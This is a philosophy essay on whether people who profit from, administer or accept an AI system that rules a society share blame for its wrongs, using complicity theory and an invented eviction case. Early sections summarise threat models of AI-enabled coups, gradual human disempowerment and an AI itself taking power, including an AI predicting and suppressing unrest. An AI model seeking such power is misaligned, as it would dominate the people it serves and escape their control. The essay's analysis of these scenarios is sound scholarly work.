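# Moral responsibility of people who benefit from a dominant AI system

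## Who is being judged, and for what

If a powerful AI system came to run a society and wronged some of its members, would the people who profited from it, worked for it or simply accepted it share responsibility for the harm? Moral and political philosophers have long asked this about human rulers. Familiar cases include a clerk who stays at his desk under an occupying army, an investor in a company that uses forced labour, and a family that moves into a confiscated house. Most of the available arguments come from this older work on complicity, benefiting from injustice and collaboration with unjust regimes, and only some of them apply unchanged to a machine.

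An AI-run order is a society in which an AI system makes the main decisions about people's lives and those people can neither overturn nor escape those decisions. No society meets this definition today. The second condition excludes many cases, such as a bank that scores loan applications by computer but whose refused customers can go to court or try another bank. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar line for humanity as a whole, arguing that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people who keep effective decision rights, a way to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

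### Three forms of AI-run order

In the simplest case, a few people rule through AI systems loyal to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes how a head of state, a military official or the chief of an AI company might seize a country this way, using AI to fill posts for which rulers have always needed people. Its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. In these scenarios the AI is an instrument, and the principal wrongdoer, meaning the agent who commits the wrong rather than those who help, is an identifiable person. What philosophers have written about dictators and their servants therefore applies with few changes.

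Power could also pass to machines without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It suggests that the larger reason is that these systems cannot run without people. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. Its soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse an order, and its officials apply the law with some discretion. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

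If AI systems do most of the work, generate most of the taxable profit and fill most official posts, people lose the influence they had because they were needed. Their deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike has no force when nobody needs the workers. Where existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than humans did. The damage then spreads, as firms that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying for more of it. Citizens who once funded the state through their taxes come to depend on it for a basic income when they lose their jobs. All this can happen without a plot or a malfunctioning machine, because firms and ministries that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence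 outcomes in any way that matters.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment, and the relative version is harder for a theory of responsibility to handle. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy in an economy that is rich on paper, which leaves few beneficiaries to judge. (A beneficiary is anyone a wrong leaves better off, whether or not they helped bring it about.) In relative disempowerment, people may keep their wealth or even gain, crime may fall and public services may improve, while elections continue but decide less and less. Most people would then be doing well by the usual measures and would have something to lose by objecting.

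Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind treat technology as nearly the only actor. In them, according to Jedlička, feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to great upheavals. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do give a reason why resistance might fail: a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. But that answer requires the AI to be in place before the opposition forms, and nobody has shown that events would happen in that order. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Whatever its effect on the forecast, the image matters for responsibility, because if the handover were inevitable,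 it would be hard to justify blaming anyone for going along with it.

Many people may remain involved for a long time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, distinguishes a person's loss of control in one situation from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous machines. Owners would be involved too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who imagines people delegating more and more to the tools of the two leading AI companies, which increases the owners' influence. Past some point, a gradual handover like this is hard to distinguish from rule by a few.

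The remaining possibility is that an AI system itself holds power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what people would lose if that happened, and the answer depends on which of two meanings "power" has. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things is the capacity to act in a broad range of ways, including the capacity to build a good life. One party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer gets rich, and the patients can do more as well. The standard reasons for expecting AI systems to acquire power concern power to do things, so it does not follow that people will lose power if AI systems gain it.

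Bales supplies further premises that the argument needs. An AI system would have a motive to control people if it could use their labour or if they could threaten its goals, which supposes a system strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough for humans to matter to it. Force would also have to work better for it than trade. The most radical losses depend on vast, long-lasting goals, since a system that aims only to advise on one share trade within the next minute has little use for the rest of civilisation. Separately, a system with an open-ended goal could take the land and materials that people live on, whether or not those people were useful or dangerous to it. Bales called the existing case for such strong assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

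An AI takeover is only a possibility, but it shows how different people's losses can be. Bales calls illegitimate power over people domination. A basketball coach, in an example Bales takes from Amy Allen, does not dominate the players by deciding how they train and who plays where, because they consent and the decisions are for their good. People suffer incapacitation when they lose the means to build a decent daily life, and humanity suffers disenfranchisement to the extent that it loses influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales concentrates on power in active use, but a wider sense of domination, which goes back to Philip Pettit, is more useful for people who prosper under an AI system. In this sense, people are dominated if they are subject to a power that can interfere with them at will, even if it never does. A person may therefore get a better home and better medicine from an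 AI system, and so more power to do things, while also coming under its domination.

### What exists in 2026

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to a stepwise handover. Gulf News, in *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, reports a target of moving half of federal services and operations to AI agents within two years. Every agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions, and the government has ruled out about 30 per cent of services because a mistake there would be too serious. WAM (2026), in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services*, says that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform uses AI to process 95 per cent of requests and renews certain licences before the holder asks. Automatic licence renewal is far less serious than an eviction that no court can reverse. WAM is the state news agency and Gulf News relies on a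 minister, so both give the government's own view of its safeguards.

Albania went further in name when its government made a chatbot called Diella a minister in September 2025 and gave it a role in public procurement. DW found that Diella still appeared on the state's online portal as an avatar that greeted users with simple answers. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that a year after the appointment, Diella's part in tenders remained unclear and the head of the procurement agency described the project as still in development. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* records Prime Minister Edi Rama's promise that anyone will be able to check the process by hand. Yet the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken that question to the Constitutional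 Court. Prosecutors are investigating the agency that runs Diella over rigged tenders, though there is no sign that anyone used the platform itself for fraud.

As for a system that holds power itself, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current systems lack the capabilities needed for a full loss of human control but are improving in the relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary.

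### An invented country

No real case exists, so the example here is invented. In a country of ten million people, an AI system allocates housing, credit and medical care. No court can overturn its decisions, and people have no other way to get a flat, a loan or an operation. Average income has risen by a fifth under the system. Every year it evicts 5,000 families from one region, without a hearing or compensation.

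If each family loses 100,000 in the country's currency, full compensation would cost 500 million a year, or 50 per resident. Money is therefore not obviously the obstacle. A hearing differs from compensation because, if it could change the result, it would give people some power over the system.

The example leaves open how the system came to rule because that affects who the main wrongdoer is. If a clique controls the system, the clique is to blame for the evictions. If ministries handed over their decisions one at a time, there may be no single culprit. If nobody controls the system, the question is whether a machine can be a wrongdoer at all.

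Five residents have different relationships to the AI system, and two of them profit from it. One is a shareholder who chose to invest in the company that supplies the system and receives 20,000 a year. The other is a tenant whom the system moved, without asking him, into a flat worth 60,000 more than his old one. The family evicted from that flat lost 100,000.

Two others are administrators, people who carry out, maintain or supervise the system's decisions. One is an official who signs 50 eviction notices a year and could lose four of them without anybody noticing. The official is one of 100 in the same post, who together sign all 5,000 notices. The other is an engineer who keeps the system running and never handles an eviction.

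The fifth, a shop assistant, only accepts the order. She signs a declaration of support once a year because she would lose her job if she refused.

These relations overlap. The official and the engineer draw salaries, and the shop assistant may well have shared in the rise in incomes. But it helps to distinguish profiting, administering and accepting, because a reason to condemn the official for what he signs may not apply to the tenant, who signed nothing.

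### Four senses of responsibility

To call any of the five responsible for the evictions can mean four different things.

Calling people responsible for the evictions can mean that their actions helped cause them. The official's signature helps cause each of his 50 evictions, whatever he thinks while signing. Calling people responsible can also mean that they deserve blame for what they did or failed to do, which depends on further facts, such as what they knew and what they would have lost by refusing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may injure a pedestrian and deserve no blame. Complicity, which is responsibility for one's own part in a wrong committed mainly by someone else, usually comes up in discussions of blame, and philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit.

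Liability to repair means owing compensation or restitution, and need not imply blame. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith is not to blame, but most people would say that she should give it back once the owner turns up. The last sense, a duty to change things, concerns what a person should do from now on. If a passenger collapses on a train, a doctor on board ought to help, even though she did not cause the illness and owes no compensation for it.

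The tenant's case shows why one word cannot describe the responsibility of all four people. He did not cause the eviction, since the family had left before he received the flat. It is hard to blame him for an allocation he never requested, at least until he learns where the flat came from. He might still owe the family some or all of his 60,000, and a person could believe this without thinking any worse of him. The official gains no flat from the evictions, so the dispute about him is mostly over blame. The shareholder may both deserve blame and owe money. The shop assistant's signature does not cause any evictions, but a few million such signatures might make the system appear to have the country's consent.

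A duty to change things faces a particular difficulty in an AI-run order, because people cannot owe what they cannot do, and the subjects of such an order by definition cannot overturn its decisions. They may still be able to change the system by acting together, or to soften its effects in individual cases, as the official could with four notices a year. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when no realistic means of restoring human influence remains, and they allow that slow dependence could lead to it without any acute disaster. The duty would matter most during that slow period, while change was still possible and many of the people able to bring it about were benefiting from the existing arrangements.

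## What makes a person complicit

The official signs his 50 notices, the engineer keeps the system running and the shareholder collects his 20,000, but none of them decided that any family should lose its home. If they are complicit in the evictions, something must connect what they did with what the system did, and philosophers disagree about what. Some think a person must have helped cause the wrong. Others think it is enough to join in on purpose, even if it changes nothing. Still others think it is enough to contribute knowingly, whatever the person hopes will happen.

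### Contributing through somebody else

*Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) defends the causal account, which starts from the idea that each person answers for their own acts and not for other people's. But some of a person's own acts contribute to what others do. Someone who hires a hitman does not kill anyone, but still has to answer for the hiring. A person is therefore complicit in another's wrong only by contributing to it.

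Gardner argues that principal wrongdoers and accomplices both cause harm, but accomplices cause it through another wrongdoer. A parent who goes away for a month, leaving a toddler locked in the house without food, kills the child. If the parent instead fails to stop someone else from poisoning the toddler, the poisoner does the killing, though the parent may well be an accomplice. Sanford Kadish, whose *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) is a standard work on complicity in criminal law, had pointed out that nobody can eat or have sex by getting another person to do it. Gardner thinks the same holds for killing, torturing and enslaving, so someone who brings these about through another wrongdoer is an accomplice.

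The contribution does not have to be necessary. Suppose a man lends tools to a burglar who could have got into the house without them. If the burglar uses the tools, the lender has helped him and is an accomplice. If the tools turn out to be useless, the lender has only tried to help, which may still be wrong. Gardner follows English law in thinking that trying to help is not complicity, just as attempted murder is not murder.

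The official meets Gardner's test for complicity in each of his 50 evictions, even if colleagues would have signed instead. The engineer meets it too, since the system she maintains carries out the evictions. It is harder to say whether the shareholder does. An investor who buys newly issued shares gives the company money to build with, but one who buys existing shares from another investor gives it nothing directly. Receiving a dividend does not settle whether the shareholder is complicit, because Gardner sets aside profiting from a wrong after the event and thinks it can be misleading to call that complicity.

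Failing to prevent a wrong can also contribute to it, so the causal account covers some omissions. How many it covers depends on whether people should care about other people's wrongs as much as their own. Gardner is sympathetic to the view that they should. But most people are better placed to prevent their own wrongs than anyone else's, so they will usually do more good by attending to their own conduct. A resident who hears about an eviction in another town is therefore unlikely to be complicit merely because he did nothing.

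### Taking part without making a difference

The causal account has trouble with large groups. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an essay on the philosopher who has pressed this problem hardest, sets out two assumptions that most people grow up with: I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and only if I could have controlled whether it happened. In a large group, it may be true of every member that they neither made a difference nor had control, and then nobody is accountable for what the group did.

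In *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, Lawson (2011) imagines three attackers who each stab a victim once. In one version, the victim bleeds to death from all three wounds but would have survived any two, so each attacker can say that their own blow was not enough to kill. In another, each wound would have been fatal by itself, so each attacker can say that the victim would have died anyway. A court would convict all three of murder. Lawson argues that the ordinary idea that people answer for what they themselves brought about does not explain why the court would be right.

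Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. So many crews took part that, as he describes it, no bomber made an individual difference or controlled the total outcome. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), Kutz still regards all of them as implicated in the firestorm.

Kutz reaches this conclusion through an account of acting together. If two people are planning a picnic, one may buy the cheese and the other the wine. Each shops alone, but buys the item as their part of the picnic. Kutz calls this a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something a group is doing, where the part is whatever one ought to do if the group is to succeed. The members must have overlapping goals, but they need not watch or respond to one another. The person who bought the cheese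 is the sole author of that purchase, but both people are authors of the picnic. Kutz argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is therefore accountable for what the group does together, regardless of the difference they made. Each bomber is accountable for the raid because he flew in order to do his part in it.

Defenders of a causal requirement for complicity have replied to the Dresden example. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold that complicity requires at least a potential causal contribution. If all four marksmen in a firing squad hit the heart at once, none of them makes the difference, but any one of them would have if the other three guns had jammed. Lepora and Goodin call such an act potentially essential, and they think the same reasoning explains much of what is puzzling about Dresden. They also point out that in an ordinary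 raid each crew's bombs usually kill some people whom no other bombs would have killed. Gardner also thinks that Kutz abandoned causation too quickly.

I find this answer mostly convincing about Dresden, where every crew did drop bombs. But if any imaginable situation counted, almost any act could have made the difference, and the requirement would rule out very little. Lepora and Goodin count only situations that could fairly easily have arisen, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

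The accounts differ more clearly over a member who does nothing, such as a hundred-and-first official who takes the post and waits at his desk, ready to sign, but never receives a notice. On Gardner's account, he has not contributed to any eviction unless his presence encouraged or helped somebody else. Lepora and Goodin count a back-up assassin as a contributor even if she never fires because the first shot kills, since the first gun might have jammed. They could compare the official to her. On Kutz's account, the answer depends on whether he took up his post as a part in the scheme. Lawson goes further and considers someone who tries hard to contribute to a genocide but fails, while the others carry it out anyway. He does not think her failure excuses her. Tracy Isaacs had earlier objected to Kutz that nobody can be responsible for taking part in a collective act that never takes place.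 That is true, but it does not apply to Lawson's case, since the genocide did take place.

### Whether Kutz's account includes too many people

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of collective action, objects that if participation alone makes people accountable for the whole, we might reasonably blame any single bomber for the destruction of the city. Isaacs adds that a leader and a minor follower meet the same condition, so the account gives no reason to treat them differently.

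Kutz thinks people who take part in the same project can be accountable to different degrees. He describes a company that makes land mines and sells them to poor countries at war. The vice-president for sales has to promote the mines, perhaps by stressing how destructive they are, and cannot do her job without identifying with their sale and use. A mid-level engineer may think of his work as producing control modules. He shares the company's aim when it is described that way, but may not when it is described as "selling land mines." He is accountable, though less so than the vice-president. The clerk who ships the boxes is even less closely involved.

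Lawson tries to explain the difference without returning to causation. The clerk may work twelve-hour shifts while the vice-president comes in now and then to make a decision, and the company could not run without either of them, so the amount each person causes cannot be what makes the vice-president worse. Lawson looks instead at how far a job obliges its holder to treat the group's goal as worth achieving for its own sake. The vice-president has to pursue sales and check whether she is succeeding, while the clerk only has to get packages to their destination. Lawson then uses causal contribution to compare people who have the same kind of role.

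This makes the official in the invented country fairly clearly more complicit than the engineer. His task is eviction, and to do it well he must make sure that his notices are valid and that families leave. The engineer maintains a system that also allocates operations and loans, so she can do her job well while caring only about those. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* supports a similar conclusion on other grounds, arguing that a person may be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles that make up the institution. The official's post would not exist without the rule that allows eviction without a hearing, whereas hospitals and banks would need engineers under almost any rules.

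Another way to answer Gilbert's objection is to separate what people are to blame for from how much they are to blame. Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, call these the scope and the degree of blameworthiness. A bomber might be to blame for the whole raid, but only slightly. They argue that the scope widens as members of a group share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what they are doing. If that is right, working under an AI system could narrow it. Officials in an ordinary ministry discuss cases, encourage each other and pick up each other's habits. If each of the 100 officials receives instructions from the system and never meets the others, they influence one another less, and it is harder to blame any one of them for the other 4,950 evictions.

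A clerk with a family to feed and few other jobs to choose from may also be justified in staying. Lawson accepts this and thinks that a remote contribution needs only a weak justification. For him, whether someone implicated in a wrong is blameworthy depends on all the circumstances. This makes the account much less harsh, but it also means that Kutz's principle identifies who took part, while how much they are to blame depends mostly on the details of their role and situation.

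### When there is no shared plan

Kutz's account may also include too few people. It requires a group with a goal, but people with no common goal cause some of the largest harms. Kutz himself says that motorists are not intentional participants in a collective act of pollution. They are trying to get to work, and nobody aims to warm the climate.

Lawson thinks this is a mistake and changes the principle. In his version, people are accountable for what others do when they knowingly contribute to a harm that everyone's contributions produce together, even if nobody aimed at it. As in Kutz's version, they are accountable for the harm they do together, regardless of how much difference each person makes. Lawson argues that what matters is how people ought to understand their actions, and that a motorist who knows that emissions add up cannot fairly describe herself as only driving to work.

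The change matters a great deal for an AI-run order. If a clique controls the system, its staff may well share a project with the clique, and Kutz's account then applies to them much as it does to the land-mine company. But if power passed to the system one ministry at a time, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there may never have been a project to join. One ministry might have used the system to shorten queues and another to reduce bad loans. The people who made these decisions look more like motorists than bombers. They are accountable for the result only on Lawson's version, and only if they knew what the decisions would add up to.

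People will often not meet that condition. Someone who installs the first automated queue has little reason to foresee an eviction ten years later that can't be appealed. Lawson considers including harms that people ought to know about, but leaves this aside because it would raise hard questions about how much everyone must find out. His principle is also unclear, because he says that people must knowingly contribute, yet that it does not matter whether they make a causal contribution. For the single motorist, he relies on the claim that plants would absorb one car's emissions before the emissions did any harm, which is doubtful because every tonne adds to the total. If each driver does add something, however small, the causal account can include motorists without a new principle.

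### The supplier who knows

Lepora and Goodin think a person can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. They describe a woman who drugs her husband so that she can see her lover. A doctor who knows what the drugs are for prescribes them for a huge sum of money. He does not care about the affair, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. Lepora and Goodin think he is plainly complicit in the wrong to the husband, assuming she could not have got the drugs without him.

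Lepora and Goodin conclude that complicity requires much less than Kutz thinks. The person's contribution must have been neither involuntary nor accidental. The person must also have known, or been at fault for not knowing, that the act contributed and that what it contributed to was wrong. The person need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in. Participants act from inside a project, but people can also contribute from outside it. For example, someone who gives a Boy Scout money at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop.

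Lepora and Goodin argue that even if responsibility requires an intention, people who contribute to a wrong without wanting it still have one, because they intend the act that contributes to it. The person who signs a cheque for a militia intends to sign it, even if she does not intend the militia to buy weapons and kill people. Likewise, the official cannot escape responsibility by saying that he never wanted anyone evicted, because he meant to sign and knew what would follow.

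The doctor's case counts against Kutz if taking part requires a shared goal. Kutz could answer that the doctor intends his part in the sale, a joint act whose known purpose is the drugging. But this makes the shared goal very thin, and it seems simpler to say that the doctor knowingly helped. On the causal account, the doctor is also complicit provided the drugs worked, but not if the wife never used them. Lepora and Goodin hold that a potential contribution is enough, because people have to choose before they know how things will turn out.

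Lepora and Goodin apply "at fault for not knowing" only to facts that a person could have discovered and that were worth the time and effort. The engineer should probably have looked at the system's eviction figures if they were published, but if they were secret, she may have had no way to find out. Criminal law is more cautious about such people. In a later article, Kadish asks whether reckless help, where someone ignores a risk of aiding a crime, can ever be an acceptable basis for conviction.

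Lepora and Goodin set the threshold for complicity low because crossing it means only that a person has a case to answer. She may be able to answer it, for instance by showing that helping was the least bad thing to do. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, disagrees and holds that an accomplice's contributing act is always blameworthy. The dispute is partly about words, since Mellema could accept that the same person did the right thing and say that she was therefore no accomplice. Lepora and Goodin's usage seems better to me in practice because it lets an official admit that he is helping to do wrong before he has worked out whether he is justified.

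### Collaborators, colluders and people who are merely nearby

In everyday speech, "complicit" covers a wide range of conduct. Lepora and Goodin distinguish several kinds. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their book, sorts these by whether the person commits the wrong, contributes to it or does neither. The table defines them, with examples from the invented country.

| Term | What the person does | An example | Standing |
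|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint wrongdoing | Shares the plan and performs the same act | Two rulers order the evictions together | Co-principal |
| Co-operation | Shares the plan and performs a different part | One ruler picks the region, another sends the police | Co-principal |
| Conspiracy | Helps to make the plan | A minister helps to design the eviction rule | Co-principal in the planning |
| Collusion | Plans the wrong with others in secret | The minister and the supplier agree on it privately | Co-principal |
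| Collaboration | Goes along with a plan that others made | The official signs the notices | Complicit |
| Connivance | Tacitly assents by overlooking the wrong | An inspector ignores an unlawful eviction | Complicit only if this contributes |
| Condoning | Forgives the wrong | A bishop pardons last year's evictions | Complicit only if this contributes |
| Consorting | Keeps close company with wrongdoers | A friend dines with the minister every week | Complicit only if this contributes |
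| Contiguity | Is physically close to the wrong | A neighbour lives next to an evicted family | Complicit only if this contributes |

Lepora and Goodin also use "complicity simpliciter" for knowing contributions that fit none of these descriptions. The term probably covers the shareholder if his money reached the company. The inspector's silence becomes complicity if it assures those in charge that nobody will report the next eviction. The bishop's pardon cannot have caused last year's evictions, but it may help sustain the practice and so contribute to next year's. The neighbour merely lives next door and contributes nothing.

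The distinction between contributing to a wrong and committing it matters for people who build technology. According to the summary, a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harms and may not be blameworthy at all. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals, because they have made the regime's plan their own. The engineer in the invented country looks more like a contributor, because she keeps a general system running. If she had written the module that selects families for eviction, knowing its purpose, she would be much closer to the consultants.

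The summary treats coercion as an excuse. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint collaborates with the robbers and is complicit, but not blameworthy. An engineer who helps build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to fire her also collaborates. Being fired is a lesser threat than being shot, so it may reduce her blame without removing it.

### Silence

People sometimes call others complicit for saying nothing. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (Donohue, 2024) argues that silence can make a person complicit, and that neither causation nor participation explains why. One example is Benedict, a board member who knows that his corporation is doing serious wrong and does not object to the other directors, the regulators or the press. He seems complicit even though his silence may have changed nothing and he may not have meant to take part in anything.

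Donohue explains this by appealing to duties people have regarding one another's reasoning. Most people already accept some of these duties, since they think it is wrong to lie or manipulate. The duties must have limits, because no one can be responsible for every bad decision others make, but Donohue thinks they include taking reasonable care not to create or confirm false beliefs in others, even by staying silent. If a person fails in such a duty regarding someone else's act, and the act is wrong, that failure is enough to make the person complicit and explains why they are. Benedict's role as a board member gives him a duty to speak, and he fails in it by keeping quiet.

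The criticism of the causal account is too hasty. Gardner allows that failing to prevent a wrong can contribute to it, and Lepora and Goodin count connivance as complicity when it encourages the wrongdoer. Donohue acknowledges that some philosophers think omissions can be causes, and suggests that they would then need a way to tell which omissions matter. The duties could provide a way to do this. Donohue also groups Lepora and Goodin with Kutz among those who base complicity on intentional participation, but Lepora and Goodin explicitly reject that requirement.

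Suppose instead that speaking could not have changed anything. On the causal account, Benedict would have failed in his duty as a director without becoming complicit in what the corporation did. Donohue would say that he is also complicit. I am not sure how much this disagreement matters. Both sides think he should have spoken and deserves criticism, but they disagree over whether he is partly responsible for the corporation's wrong. That might matter to the victims, who could reasonably resent him for their injuries if he is complicit, but only for his cowardice if he is not.

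Donohue deliberately leaves open the exact content of the duties, so the view does not yet settle who must speak in an AI-run order, but it helps identify the audience for an objection. If the system does not take objections into account, an official's silence cannot mislead it or reinforce its mistakes, but it can mislead his colleagues or reinforce theirs, because they may take it as a sign that he sees nothing wrong. The case of a shareholder who keeps quiet at the annual meeting is similar to Benedict's but weaker, since shareholders do not usually have a director's duty to oversee the company.

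### A formula for blame

Once a person counts as complicit, the next problem is how much blame they deserve. Lepora and Goodin make it a function of four factors: how bad the principal wrong is, how far the helper is responsible for the contributing act, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The online summary gives the formula in symbols:

`CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)`

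CB is the complicit person's blameworthiness, RF is the responsibility factor, BF is the badness factor, CF is the contribution factor and SP is shared purpose. RF depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew that they were contributing and knew that the principal was doing wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, and the person was not at fault for their ignorance, RF and CB are both zero. A person can still be blameworthy when SP is zero, as with the doctor who only wants the money.

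The contribution factor combines several considerations, with no rule for adding them up. One is centrality, or how likely it is that the wrong depends on this person's act. Lepora and Goodin list the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability and take the share in which the act is necessary. If the official can lose 4 of his 50 notices unnoticed and the system would reissue the other 46, his signature is necessary for 4 in 50 evictions, so its centrality is 0.08. But he is also the last person to act before the eviction, which makes his contribution very proximate. It also matters whether the act is reversible, when it takes place, whether the person made the plan or took it from others, and how actively they adjust their conduct to make the plan succeed.

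This example uses invented scores. Responsibility and contribution range from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10. The evictions have a badness of 10. The official knows what he signs and could resign, but he would lose his salary. The engineer has only a vague idea of the evictions. The shareholder knows about them, could sell his shares tomorrow, and wants the system to succeed because he profits from it.

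| | RF | CF | SP | RF × BF × CF | RF × SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Engineer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Shareholder | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The official is the most blameworthy of the three, but each person's total depends most on a different score. For the official, that score is contribution. If we count only centrality and reduce his CF from 0.5 to 0.08, his total falls to about 1.4, the lowest of the three. The engineer's total depends most on what she knows. If she reads a full report on the evictions and keeps working, her responsibility score might rise to 0.9 and her total to 6.3, well above the official's. Two thirds of the shareholder's total comes from shared purpose. He wants profit and does not want evictions as such. If the company earned a fee for every eviction, it would be harder to separate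 wanting profit from wanting evictions, and an SP of 5 would raise his total to 5.4.

Changing the badness of the wrong also changes the ranking, because the formula multiplies contribution by badness but leaves shared purpose as it is. With a badness of 2, the shareholder scores about 2.0, the official 1.6 and the engineer 1.1. Taken literally, the formula implies that sharing a thief's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's, which is hard to believe. One could multiply shared purpose by badness too, but that would be a different formula. The scales are also not fully specified, since in the summary a full contribution scores 1 but the maximum for shared purpose has no number.

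The formula also does not specify which wrong to score. The official contributes a great deal to his own 50 evictions but only 1 per cent of the signatures for all 5,000, so scoring the smaller wrong raises his contribution and lowers the badness. The engineer contributes to all 5,000, but less directly.

The charge of false precision is therefore fair if anyone treats the totals as measurements, but Lepora and Goodin do not need them to be measurements. The abstract of their book presents the formula as a decision heuristic, and a reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* calls the framework "a bit clunky" but thinks it will help people work through their own predicament. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, uses the four factors to assess two lawyers who served in the Third Reich without assigning any numbers. Used this way, the factors still imply that nobody bears blame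 for complicity if they had no responsibility for the contributing act, whatever scales we choose. They also imply that a person cannot avoid blame just by not wanting the harm.

The formula makes a helper's blame depend on how bad the wrong is, not on how blameworthy the person who directly commits it is. Lepora and Goodin illustrate the difference with a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Jim acts under duress while Sam acts freely, so Sam is more to blame. The official could therefore deserve blame even if it made no sense to blame the machine. But the formula still requires a wrong to which he contributed. If the machine is no more capable of wrongdoing than a flood is, it is not obvious that there was a wrong, or that the official was only helping.

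## Whether responsibility can pass to the machine

If a machine cannot do wrong, a short argument leads to a surprising conclusion about the people who help it.

1. People are complicit only if they contribute to a wrong that somebody else commits.
2. Only a moral agent, meaning something that can understand moral reasons and act on them, can commit a wrong.
3. The AI system is not a moral agent.
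4. The evictions are the system's doing and nobody else's.

If all four premises are true, nobody has wronged the evicted families and nobody is complicit in their eviction. They have lost their homes much as they might have in a flood.

Premise 1 only restates what complicity is, and premise 2 is hard to reject, since a flood destroys homes without wronging anyone. So the weak point must be premise 3 or premise 4. Either the machine is a moral agent, or the evictions are also acts of people or of the institution they work for.

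### The people as principals

Gardner holds that someone who causes harm with no other wrongdoer in between is a principal, not an accomplice. Criminal law treats cases involving innocent helpers the same way. Someone who kills by posting poisoned chocolates is a murderer, and the postman who unknowingly delivers them is neither a murderer nor an accomplice.

If the AI system is not a moral agent, the official's responsibility for what happens to the families cannot pass to it, just as a poisoner's responsibility cannot pass to the post that delivers the poison. The argument then makes the official's position worse, because he counts as one of the people who evict the families rather than as a helper in somebody else's evictions.

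How many other people this applies to depends on how the system came to rule. If a clique controls the system, it uses it as the poisoner uses the post, so its members are the principals and the official is an ordinary accomplice. If ministries handed over their decisions one at a time, each minister made a choice, but none of them chose to evict 5,000 families a year. If nobody controls the system, nobody is using it. The official still signs 50 notices knowing what a notice does, which is enough to make him responsible for those evictions. But the engineer who keeps the servers running and the shareholder who buys shares do not seem to evict anyone. If they are responsible, it must be because they helped to keep a harmful system running.

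### Responsibility gaps

Many philosophers doubt that people can fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for a machine if they know how it behaves and can control it, a condition the maker of a conventional machine usually meets. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought it unfair to hold either of them responsible for those things, and since the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is.

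Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have already surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes make choices they could not foresee. The commanding officer did not order the attack, and punishing an aircraft makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. He did not treat the gap as an excuse for the people who deploy such weapons.

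Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems. There may be nobody who deserves blame for a harm, nobody who can explain to the injured person why it happened, or nobody who can explain it to a parliament or a court. The people who build and use a system may also not know what they are supposed to do to prevent harm. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. For example, a law that fined the supplier for every eviction would make somebody pay, but there would still be nobody who could tell an evicted family why the system chose their flat.

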